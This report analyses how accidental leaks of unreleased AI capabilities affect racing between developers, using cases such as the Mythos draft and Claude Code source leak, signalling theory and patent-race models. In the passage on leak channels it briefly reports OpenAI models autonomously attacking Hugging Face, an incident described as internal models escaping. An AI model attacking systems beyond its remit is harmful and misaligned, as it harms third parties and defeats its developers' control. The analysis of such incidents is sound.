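# How accidental capability leaks shape racing between AI developers

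## What an accidental capability leak is

In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic left a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly searchable data store. When *Fortune* magazine asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the most capable model it had built (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

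An accidental capability leak is a disclosure of a developer's unreleased capability that the developer did not choose to make. Theft by a rival is excluded. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models, and a capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or proving a theorem. A leak counts as accidental even when someone deliberately passes a memo to a reporter, because the developer did not choose the disclosure.

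### Where the borders lie

*The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a work of legal scholarship on government secrets, takes the usual meaning of "leak" to be a targeted disclosure of confidential information by a government insider to a journalist, outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. The Mythos draft fits very little of this definition, since nobody directed it at a reader and no insider gave it anonymously to a journalist. The AI term is broader because it includes accidental disclosures as well as deliberate ones.

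Pozen left espionage, meaning disclosure to a foreign power or its agents, out of the study, and the AI definition leaves out theft by a rival for a similar reason. When a rival steals information, the victim and everyone else may not know about it. A published leak reaches rivals, investors and officials at about the same time, and each knows the others have seen it. In practice, accidental exposure and theft can be hard to distinguish. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that until Anthropic closed its data store, anyone with the technical knowledge could request unpublished files without logging in. A competitor that had quietly done this before Fortune called would have gained what a spy gains, and the public would have had no way to tell.

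Whistleblowing differs in its purpose, which is to expose danger or wrongdoing, though the warning may also reveal news about capability. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources' complaint was about control, but they also claimed that both companies held models far more powerful than anything they had released. Rivals could read that claim too, so it works as a leak whatever the sources intended.

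The Q* affair of November 2023 has the same mixture, with weaker evidence. Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board to warn of a new AI that could threaten humanity. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email after Reuters contacted the company. The warning is less well supported than the project's existence, because Reuters had not seen the letter and a source told The Verge that the board never received one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*.

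In a planned announcement, the developer chooses the date, wording and evidence. A leak can contain the same text. The Mythos draft already had headings and a publication date, so the leak mainly took away Anthropic's control over timing, and perhaps its chance to revise.

Some leaks only look like accidents. Pozen used the word "plant" for an unattributed disclosure that the president's circle makes or directs, and argued that plants depend on a supply of genuine leaks. If the government strictly punished unapproved disclosures, readers would assume that any remaining anonymous story had White House backing, and they would discount it. Tolerating real leaks keeps readers unsure which stories are plants. Between plants and leaks Pozen placed the "pleak", a disclosure that is neither quite approved nor quite forbidden. In his account, how far a disclosure counts as authorised depends on how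 close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure matches what the president wants, and whether the president would have let that person make it in that way.

Pozen was writing about American national security agencies, but allowed that some of his argument might extend to other institutions. It seems to fit companies that profit from a reputation for being ahead. An engineer who hints online at an impressive internal result has pleaked if managers notice and let it pass. Outsiders already suspect companies of deliberate leaks. When a strong model called "miqu" appeared online in January 2024, VentureBeat reported that users speculated the French developer Mistral had covertly released it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. In the Mythos case, the contents of the data store suggest that the leak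 wasn't staged. The store held close to 3,000 unpublished files, many of them discarded banners and logos, and a publicist would have had little reason to add the image whose title described an employee's "parental leave".

The December 2026 disclosures about encryption fit several categories at once. In a planned announcement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter had been developing in private since the summer, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected. It also reports that the companies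 had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That estimate is highly sensitive capability news, and an outside reader cannot tell whether it reached the press as a leak, a plant or a pleak.

### What leaks contain and how they get out

The content of a leak limits what a rival can do with it. The least informative leaks reveal only that a model exists. In November 2026, for example, the name "gpt-6.2-astra" appeared in usage records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but the model's price, specifications and release channel remained unknown, according to EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier*.

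Leaked claims about performance reveal more. In the Mythos draft, Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores" than its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also gave a loose release schedule. It said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, and that early access would go first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software. A competitor could plan its own launch around this schedule even if it distrusted the scores.

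A leak about a method shows rivals how to get a result, while a leak about performance shows only that someone has achieved it. Five days after the Mythos story, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. The code covered the "harness", the software around the model that directs its use of other tools and sets guardrails on its behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that a competitor could potentially reverse-engineer the harness and improve its own products, and judged this leak potentially more damaging to the company than the draft post.

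Claude Code is also an example of leaked materials, meaning code or weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Claude Code leak did not include any weights, but Meta's LLaMA leak of 2023 did. Leaked weights let outsiders measure a model's performance themselves instead of trusting the company's description. Outsiders tested miqu within days, and The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the first tests. But the results revealed less about Mistral's position than they seemed to, because miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, and the leaked copy was quantised, or compressed to run on smaller machines.

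Leaks also happen in different ways, the simplest being through a misconfigured server. The content management system behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and someone forgot to do so. Apple made a similar mistake in 2018, when a publicly accessible file on its website revealed the names of upcoming iPhones hours before the launch. Nolan suggested that AI coding tools probably make the problem worse, since they can crawl a site and spot file-naming patterns that a person would miss.

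A packaging error happens one step later, when a developer ships a product containing something it didn't mean to include. Anthropic, for example, uploaded Claude Code's original source to NPM, a platform for sharing software, along with the finished version that computers run. Customers with early access can also cause leaks, as happened to Mistral. Rumours among researchers leave much less evidence; the disputed case of September 2026, about work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, is an example. Memos can reach the press or the public whole, as one from Google did in 2023, or only as a reporter's description, as with the supposed Q* letter. Security incidents can also reveal what an unreleased model can do, as when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had carried out an autonomous attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*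 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes that incident.

A selection of cases from 2023 to 2026:

| Date | Content | Channel | Developer's confirmation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI: existence of the Q* project | Unnamed sources speaking to Reuters | Yes, in an internal email | Fortune |
| January 2024 | Mistral: weights of an older model, "miqu" | Employee of an early-access customer | Yes, by the chief executive | VentureBeat |
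| February 2025 | Anthropic: code of an early Claude Code | Error in a software release | Anthropic withdrew the code | Nolan |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos's existence, performance and rollout plan | Misconfigured content system | Yes | Nolan |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: about 500,000 lines of Claude Code source | Packaging error | Yes | Nolan |
| November 2026 | OpenAI: the name "gpt-6.2-astra" | Usage records of a product | Not at the time; a model of that name is now public | EconoTimes |
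| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI: progress against encryption (a mixed case) | Government warning, press reports | Yes, in a joint statement | VandeHei |

Anthropic alone accounts for three of the seven rows. That may reflect its habits, or only the attention reporters paid to it, since nobody can count the leaks that rivals noticed but the press missed.

### Races and the internal-deployment gap

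A race is a contest in which each developer gains by being ahead and can move faster by spending more or by investing less in safety. Safety investment is the time, money and computing power a developer spends on reducing the risk of harm. It draws on the same researchers, chips and months as the work of getting ahead. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

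Developers are tempted to skimp on safety because whoever launches first can win customers and investment, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company. They also have some commercial reason to be careful, since a model that misbehaves loses its maker business. Still, employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

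How tempted a developer is to shorten testing depends on what it believes about its rivals. Suppose a company has finished training a model and can test it for one month or for four. If its managers think the nearest competitor is a year behind, they expect to lose little besides some revenue by testing for the extra three months. If they think the competitor will launch in six weeks, they expect to lose first place if they test for four months. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but a leak affects the choice by changing what the managers believe about the competitor.

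Developers have to rely on beliefs about each other's capabilities because of the internal-deployment gap, the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. Anyone can test a released model, compare it with others and look up its price. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on the governance of internal deployment, noted that developers publish a system's capabilities at or shortly after release, but that it is unclear whether they assess internal systems in the same way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traced part of the problem to the law, which requires little disclosure about internal development and use and ties most obligations to release.

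The hidden models matter to a race because developers use them to help develop the next ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) noted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic had used Mythos widely internally during the later stages of the model's development, and that its staff reported a mean fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version. If gains of that size are real, a rival who looks only at released products will misjudge how fast a competitor is moving as well as how far along it is.

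According to Mills's sources, the gap was wide by late 2026, and people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders do get some information about unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But the company chose to show that result. Competitors see a model's best work without the failures around it, so they can overestimate or underestimate what else it can do.

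Charnock and colleagues proposed that AI developers disclose more about their internal models, including benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also warned that if a developer revealed it had shifted a large share of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own internal research. To reduce this risk, they suggested publishing only coarse summaries and giving the sensitive figures to regulators or to outside parties under confidentiality agreements. The risk is a conjecture, as they did not measure any competitor's reaction. However, an accidental leak would reveal the same sort of information without these safeguards.

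Three outcomes are worth tracking after a leak: rivals' timelines, safety investment, and what investors, governments and the public expect of AI. Rivals may bring work forward or add resources because of the news, which this report calls pursuit. Safety investment could fall if developers feel hurried or rise if the news frightens them. A change in any of these after a leak is poor evidence that the leak caused it. In February 2026, weeks before the Mythos draft came to light, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week. If a leak had come shortly before, one of those launches could easily have been mistaken for a response to it.

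## What rivals can learn from a leak

Rivals have good reason to discount what developers say about their own progress. A chief executive who promises a huge advance might have seen a real result, or might want to keep investors interested and engineers from leaving. The promise is easy to make in either case, which is why economists call it cheap talk. An accidental leak can be more convincing than a press release with the same text, because the developer didn't choose to release it.

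### Cheap talk and costly signals

*The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager, 2016) reviews research on how adversaries manage to convey information to each other. Much of it builds on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which communication becomes more precise as the interests of sender and receiver get closer. Every cheap-talk model also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages. The sender then has no reason to make them accurate, so the receiver is right to ignore them.

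AI developers can exaggerate a result to attract money and staff, or play it down to avoid attention from regulators and competitors. Diplomats face similar incentives, and Trager argues that what they say is informative when the incentives to overstate and to understate roughly balance. These incentives probably don't balance for a company that is raising money, because it usually gains more by exaggerating.

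Reputation somewhat limits how much an AI company can bluff. Like a diplomat caught in a lie, a company may not be believed next time if customers test its product and find that it exaggerated. But reputation matters only for claims that someone will eventually check, so a company risks very little by boasting about a model it may never release.

The economist Michael Spence studied signals that are believable because they take money or effort to send. In his best-known example, employers can't observe ability, but education is easier for more able workers. A degree can therefore reveal ability even if the worker learned nothing useful. The same logic applies to a developer that wants to look advanced. Suppose a reputation for being ahead is worth $50 million, and solving a famous mathematical problem would cost $10 million with a strong model and $80 million with a weak one. Only a developer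 with the strong model would gain by solving the problem, so rivals can infer from a solution that the model is strong. The signal would fail if solving the problem with the weak model cost $40 million, because a developer with either model would then gain by solving it.

Costly signals of capability are weak evidence of how a developer will behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that has gained a decisive advantage from AI and wants to convince another state that it won't abuse that advantage. In the model, the first state can spend money up front (sunk costs), commit to paying over time (installment costs), accept a penalty if it breaks its word (tying hands), or pay up front with a chance of recovering some of the money later (reducible costs). A developer that wants to convince rivals it will test carefully has a similar problem, which a leaked benchmark score doesn't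 solve.

### Why an accident is more convincing

In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, the political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals from indices. Signals are statements or acts that a sender can manipulate to give an impression. An index is evidence that observers believe because they think the sender can't manipulate it. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. A country's population is an index, and the size of a developer's data centres is a reasonable AI equivalent. Biologists use the word similarly, for a signal that an animal cannot give without the relevant quality, as Fraser explains.

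An accidental leak works like an index because the developer did not choose to disclose the information or decide when it came out. If Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos in March 2026, a rival might have suspected that the company was exaggerating an unfinished project to impress investors. The draft in the open data store, which Anthropic did not expect outsiders to read, showed that the company had been preparing a real launch.

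However, some claims in a leaked document are more credible than others. Anthropic wrote the draft for the public, so its unverified claims about performance were no more credible than if the company had published them as planned. Documents that a company writes for its own use are better evidence, because engineers need accurate test logs to do their work and have little reason to exaggerate in a file they don't expect outsiders to read.

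An index also stops working once observers suspect that the sender controls it. If rivals believe leaks more readily than announcements, a developer can gain by staging one. The newsletter Natural20 raised this suspicion about the Mythos leak, pointing out that the draft was polished, that the leak came days before a private summit for chief executives where Anthropic planned to show the model, and that the story drew enormous publicity.

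These facts fit an accident about as well. Companies write polished launch material shortly before a launch, so that is when they could leak it by accident. The publicity resulted from the leak and is only weak evidence of a motive. Claude Code's source code leaked a few days later, and Anthropic blamed human error in a statement to Fortune (2026). A company has no obvious reason to give competitors its source code for publicity, so the second leak makes it easier to believe that Anthropic was careless with the first.

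### A worked example

The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes the standard model of communication, in which a signal's meaning is the change it makes to the receiver's probabilities. That change depends on when senders use the signal. If a speaker says "dog" to refer to a dog four times in five and to a tree the other time, the listener should take the word to mean an 80% chance of a dog. To apply this model to a leak, a rival has to compare how often such leaks would appear if the claim were true with how often they would appear if it were false.

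Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its competitor has reached some milestone. This is the prior. A leak then appears suggesting that the competitor has got there. The developer estimates that a leak of this kind would have a probability of 0.6 if the competitor had reached the milestone and 0.1 if it had not. The first number is higher because a finished model gives more people something to write about, test and mislay. Bayes' rule gives the posterior belief, which is the probability after taking the leak into account:

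P(reached | leak) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

Now suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its competitor stages its leaks, and that a staged leak has a probability of 0.4 whether or not the competitor has reached the milestone. The probability of seeing a leak becomes the average of the genuine and staged cases. It is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 if the competitor has reached the milestone, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25 if it has not. The posterior is then:

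P(reached | leak) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.325 ≈ 46%

The leak was six times as likely under a real milestone in the first case and only twice as likely in the second. Even mild suspicion has a noticeable effect:

| Chance that the competitor stages its leaks | Belief that it has reached the milestone, after the leak |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 46% |
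| 75% | 37% |
| 100% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the developer learns nothing from the leak, because a competitor that always stages its leaks would be just as likely to produce one without reaching the milestone. Being certain that the leak was accidental, rather than certain that it was staged, makes a difference of 42 percentage points in this example. Natural20 wrote of the Mythos leak that "the effect is the same" whether it was accidental or deliberate, which may be true of the publicity but not of what rivals can learn from it.

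### Confirmations, denials and "no comment"

A leak usually leads a reporter to call the company, and the reply is further evidence. Take the developer whose belief stands at 46%, and suppose that companies reply as follows, regardless of whether they staged the leak:

| Reply | Probability if it has reached the milestone | Probability if it has not | Belief after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 60% | 5% | 91% |
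| "No comment" | 30% | 25% | 51% |
| Denial | 10% | 70% | 11% |

The denial is strong evidence here only because the example assumes that companies rarely deny the truth. If companies denied real milestones 60% of the time, a denial would lower the developer's belief only to 42%. "No comment" is weak evidence because companies with and without the milestone say it about equally often. It would reveal more coming from a company that normally denies false rumours.

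After Anthropic confirmed the Mythos leak, a competitor could reasonably accept that the model existed and still doubt how large the improvement was. A spokesperson told Fortune that early-access customers were already trying the model, and those customers could contradict the company if its claims were false. But Anthropic also described the files to Fortune as "early drafts of content considered for publication", so it hadn't endorsed every line. In the statement quoted by Natural20, Anthropic claimed "meaningful advances", a milder phrase than the draft's "dramatically higher scores".

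Rivals can also learn from attempts to hide information. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. This argument applies best when a developer hides only some information. Anthropic closed its data store after Fortune called, but any company would do that whether the files held a breakthrough or old banners, so rivals could infer little from the closure.

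### When silence is informative

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that silence can reveal as much as speech. Suppose a developer's progress is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, it can prove its number without any downside, and it wants outsiders to guess as high as possible. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would guess the average, 3, so developers at 4 and 5 would do better by disclosing. Outsiders would then know that silence meant 1, 2 or 3 and would guess 2, so developers at 3 would disclose too. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, and the guess would fall to 1.5, so developers at 2 would also disclose. Only those at 1 would have nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling, and it ends with outsiders correctly assuming the worst about anyone who stays silent.

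Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument with 324 people playing almost exactly this game. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it truthfully or say nothing, and another player guessed it. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, but 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s 11% of the time. In theory, everyone with a 2 should have reported it. Those who stayed silent benefited, however, because receivers who got no report and no feedback between rounds guessed about 2.25 on average, higher than the average number senders were hiding.

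Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round. Their average guess after silence fell to about 1.9, and senders eventually disclosed all but the worst numbers. AI developers rarely get such quick feedback about their competitors. They may wait months to find out what a quiet company had been working on, and they may never find out if it doesn't release the model.

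Unraveling also needs conditions that AI companies often don't meet. A company must be able to prove its claims without giving up much, but proving what an unreleased model can do may mean giving outsiders access to it or revealing how it works. The company must also know its own result. Jin and colleagues note that sellers sometimes avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand it later, and a developer could avoid testing for a dangerous capability for the same reason. They also describe a model in which firms withhold good news because disclosing it now would make a later silence look bad. For example, a company that published its internal scores every month would raise suspicion the first month it stopped.

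The argument also assumes that everyone knows what the sender wants others to believe. A developer may want investors to think it is far ahead and regulators to think it isn't, and a public statement reaches both. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* concerns this kind of uncertainty about an audience's preferences. It cites one study in which top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and middling ones the most likely, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't display their hygiene grades. So a rival can't safely take a leading AI company's silence as a sign of weakness.

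Silence is easier to interpret when it follows regular publication. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, for example, inferred that the Americans had a secret project when fission research disappeared from journals. Outsiders can't notice a similar change at AI companies that have never published much about their internal models.

### How leaked information misleads

Even a genuine leak can mislead a rival about a model's capabilities, partly because many leaked documents are written as marketing. According to Natural20, Anthropic's draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic could compare Mythos with other companies' released models, but it presumably couldn't test their unreleased ones. This internal-deployment gap limits what a developer can honestly claim about its lead, and marketing copy rarely mentions it.

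Rumours also tend to grow as people pass them on. solomonneas.dev's *Claude Mythos* records that within 48 hours of the leak, people on social media were sharing unverified claims that the model had 10 trillion parameters. The Navier–Stokes rumour of September 2026 contained an error too. Repetition is also misleading, because ten posts that draw on one source look like ten pieces of evidence. In the worked example, a developer that does not suspect staging would raise its belief to 94% instead of 72% if it mistook a single leak for two independent ones.

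Leaks often show a model's best result without its cost or reliability. If a model solves a kind of problem on 2% of its attempts, a developer who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, and that success can look the same as the work of a model that succeeds every time. A competitor needs to know how many attempts the developer made and what they cost. The Mythos draft was better than most leaks in this respect, since Anthropic had at least written that the model was expensive to run.

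Dramatic news also travels further than dull news. Suppose that five reporters each have an independent source at a company, and that each source would produce a story of a breakthrough with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't. If there has been no breakthrough, there is still a 41% chance that at least one source produces a false story. A competitor that thought a breakthrough was 30% likely, and that sees a story but never hears about the sources with nothing to report, should raise its estimate to about 51%. If it assumes that only one source could have produced a story, it will raise its estimate to 72%. Vivid language can make this worse. Bostrom uses "evocation hazard" for the risk that the way someone presents information sets off harmful reactions that a dry account would not.

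Readers also make their own errors when they interpret a leak. Jervis's later work on perception, as Snyder summarises it, found that decision-makers tend to see what they expect. Managers who already fear they are behind will probably read an ambiguous leak as confirmation, while confident managers may dismiss the same document as hype.

### Feasibility news and position news

A rival can learn from a leak that something can be done at all, which is feasibility news, or who is ahead and by how much, which is position news. The same leak may contain both, but they affect a rival's plans differently and can be wrong in different ways.

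Bostrom gives the clearest account of why feasibility news matters. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. It takes several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something like a nuclear bomb is possible can make others more likely to succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one promising possibility among many, even if the idea is already public. Ding applies a related concern to AI in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), which models how warnings affect competitors.

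News that a method works can raise a rival's estimate of its own chance of success. Suppose a laboratory believes there is a 20% chance that a new training method can work at all and that, if it can, its team has a 50% chance of making it work within a year. The laboratory would then put its overall chance of success within a year at 10%. If a leak proves that another company has made the method work, that estimate rises to 50%, even though the laboratory has learned no technical details. Learning that the other company is six months ahead rather than two would not change the 50%, but it would affect what the laboratory expects to gain by finishing second.

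News that a method works stays true, whereas news of a six-month lead may be out of date by the time a competitor reads it. Exaggeration also does more damage to news about who is ahead than to news about what is possible. A leaked draft that overstates a model's scores may still prove that the model exists, but it gives a poor estimate of how far apart two companies are.

Rivals have one advantage over the public in judging where they stand in the race. They know how good their own unreleased models are. A leaked benchmark score that astonishes reporters may reassure a competitor whose internal model has already beaten it, or alarm one that thought it was ahead.

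The Mythos draft contained mostly position news, because Anthropic was claiming higher scores on kinds of tests already used on other companies' models. The Claude Code leak exposed working details, so it was closer to what Bostrom calls a data hazard, which Anthropic's competitors could exploit. The December 2026 announcement about cryptography was mainly feasibility news, because any capable team could act on it without knowing whether Anthropic or OpenAI had got further.

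## When news of a rival's progress speeds a developer up

A developer that learns it is behind may work harder to catch up or decide the race is lost. Economists have studied this choice since about 1980 with models of patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes most of the reward. Firms in these models tend to work harder when the gap is small, while the follower tends to give up when it is large, so the effect of a leak depends partly on how large a gap it reveals.

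### Close races and hopeless ones

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny head start can end a race almost immediately. In its model, the prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, and neither can gain experience faster than the other. The firm that started first will therefore be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. From then on it will never quit, so the other firm will have to. Because both firms can foresee this, the late starter drops out at once, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

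A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. It may get lucky and make an early breakthrough first, or it can speed up in secret before the leader finds out.

Fudenberg and colleagues modelled secrecy with a race in rounds. Each firm knows what the other did up to the last round but not what it is doing now. In each round a firm can rest, take one step cheaply, or take two steps at more than double the cost. If both finish in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, and a tie is settled by chance. Let the prize be $10 million, one step cost $1 million and two steps $4 million, and put the leader one step from the finish:

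- If the firms are level, both take two steps. Each pays $4 million for an even chance of $10 million, so each expects to make $1 million.
- If the follower is one step behind, it sprints 60% of the time and quits otherwise. The leader sprints 20% of the time and takes the cheap step otherwise. Neither can settle on a fixed plan, because the follower would always sprint against a leader that never did, and would always quit against one that always did.
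- If the follower is two steps behind, it quits, and the leader finishes at the cheap pace.

A leak could change the outcome by correcting a firm's belief about the gap. A firm that thought it was two steps behind has a reason to stay in the race if it learns that it is only one step behind. But a follower that leaks constantly might find it hard to catch up by surprise. In this model, as the delay in observing a rival shrinks to nothing, firms compete only when they are exactly level, because the leader can respond whenever a follower speeds up.

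Later models made the contrast less stark. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition changes its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. When they added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and efforts rose as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a similar result in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower draws level.

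The same news can push two competitors in opposite directions. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studied two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win, and proved that a rival's first breakthrough discourages a firm that hasn't had one and encourages a firm that has. To see the size of the effect, take a prize worth 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and a research cost equal to half the square of effort. Solving Kocourek's equations gives these levels of effort, where effort is the rate at which a firm makes breakthroughs:

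| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Firm has one breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a firm learns that its rival has made a breakthrough, it cuts its effort by 29% if it has made none itself and raises its effort by 48% if it has already made one. A firm's effort depends on how much its next breakthrough would improve its prospects. For a firm with none, that breakthrough would have put it ahead, but now it would only bring it level. A firm with one can still win outright with its next, and it has more to gain from doing so quickly because its position is now less safe.

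These figures assume that each firm can see the other's progress. When progress is secret, Kocourek found, a firm without a breakthrough gradually eases off as it grows more convinced that its rival has succeeded, while a firm with one works harder and harder. A leak instead changes a firm's effort suddenly, either up or down. In Kocourek's model, a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough but can't prove that it hasn't. A leaked memo about a failed training run could provide that second kind of proof, and might encourage a competitor that had been about to give up.

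Firms in these models announce progress when they expect the news to discourage a rival. In Kocourek's model, firms reveal a breakthrough only if research is difficult and the rival has not already revealed its own. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, found that a leader sometimes discloses results even though they help its rival, because disclosure shows commitment and may persuade the rival to leave. In *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), firms announce a success if it comes early enough and suppress it otherwise. Accidental leaks can also happen when the news would not discourage rivals, so they should speed rivals up more often than announcements do. A study of announcements alone would probably underestimate this effect.

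### News that the goal is feasible

Kocourek deliberately left news about feasibility out of the model, but *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) includes it. In that paper's model, two firms pay a constant cost to work on a first stage that may turn out to be impossible, such as developing a new supersonic engine for a fighter jet, and either can quit permanently at any time. When one firm succeeds, the other learns that the stage is solvable, but it has also fallen behind.

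According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Shao and colleagues (2026) study milestones that signal both feasibility and a wider lead, and show that firms disclose them when the news would discourage rivals more than encourage them. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) identify when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing.

A small calculation shows how the two effects work against each other. In the earlier example, a leak raised a laboratory's estimate of its own chance of success with a new training method from 10% to 50%. Suppose that trying the method costs $15 million and being first is worth $100 million. Before the leak, with no known competitor, the expected payoff is $10 million, which is less than the cost, so the laboratory doesn't start.

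After the leak, success pays only if the laboratory gets to market first. The laboratory breaks even if it would be first 30% of the time. If it thinks it would still be first 40% of the time, the attempt is worth $20 million and it should start. At 20%, the attempt is worth $10 million again, and the laboratory stays out.

Evidence that a method works matters less to a laboratory that was already confident it would. If the laboratory had put the chance at 90%, the leak would raise its own chance of success only from 45% to 50%, and even a modest lead would outweigh that increase. A leak about an unexpected method is therefore more likely to prompt new projects than a leak about a result that everyone expected soon.

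### A safety warning as news for competitors

On 7 April 2026, after the leaked draft had revealed Claude Mythos, Anthropic announced that a preview version had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders patch the affected systems. Competitors also learned from the warning that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

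Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* opens with the example of this announcement. A week later, OpenAI expanded its own programme of trusted access for cybersecurity. The timing suggests a response, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding notes that no one can tell from the public record whether Anthropic's announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published benchmark results with the warning, so OpenAI didn't have to infer progress from the described danger alone. Nor is giving defenders wider access necessarily an attempt to catch up with a rival. Ding cites OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which followed a rumour, as separate evidence that developers respond to news of progress.

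The paper's model leaves out benchmark results to isolate what a competitor would infer from a warning alone. Laboratory A evaluates its AI model and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether it has reached an advanced milestone, which Laboratory B can't observe. If A finds such evidence, it can publish a warning or keep quiet. A warning proves that the danger is real and lets defenders act, but doesn't directly reveal A's progress. B then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by bringing a training run forward.

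The paper's illustration uses these values, in arbitrary units of payoff except for the probabilities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that A finds a danger | 0.2 |
| q | Chance that A is advanced if it has found one | 0.7 |
| q0 | Chance that A is advanced if it has not | 0.1 |
| vH | B's gain from accelerating if A is advanced | 10 |
| vL | B's gain from accelerating if A is not advanced | 0 |
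| c | B's basic cost of accelerating | 3 |
| h | B's extra risk cost if the danger is real | 3 |
| KH | A's loss from pursuit if A is advanced | 3 |
| KL | A's loss from pursuit if A is not advanced | 1 |
| C | Highest possible cost to A of reporting | 12 |

The assumption that vH exceeds vL is essential. It means that B gains more by hurrying when A is advanced, because there is a market to lose and still time to contest it. B's overall payoff from accelerating, compared with keeping to its plan, is then:

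| | A is advanced | A is not advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 | 0 − 3 − 3 = −6 |
| No danger found | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

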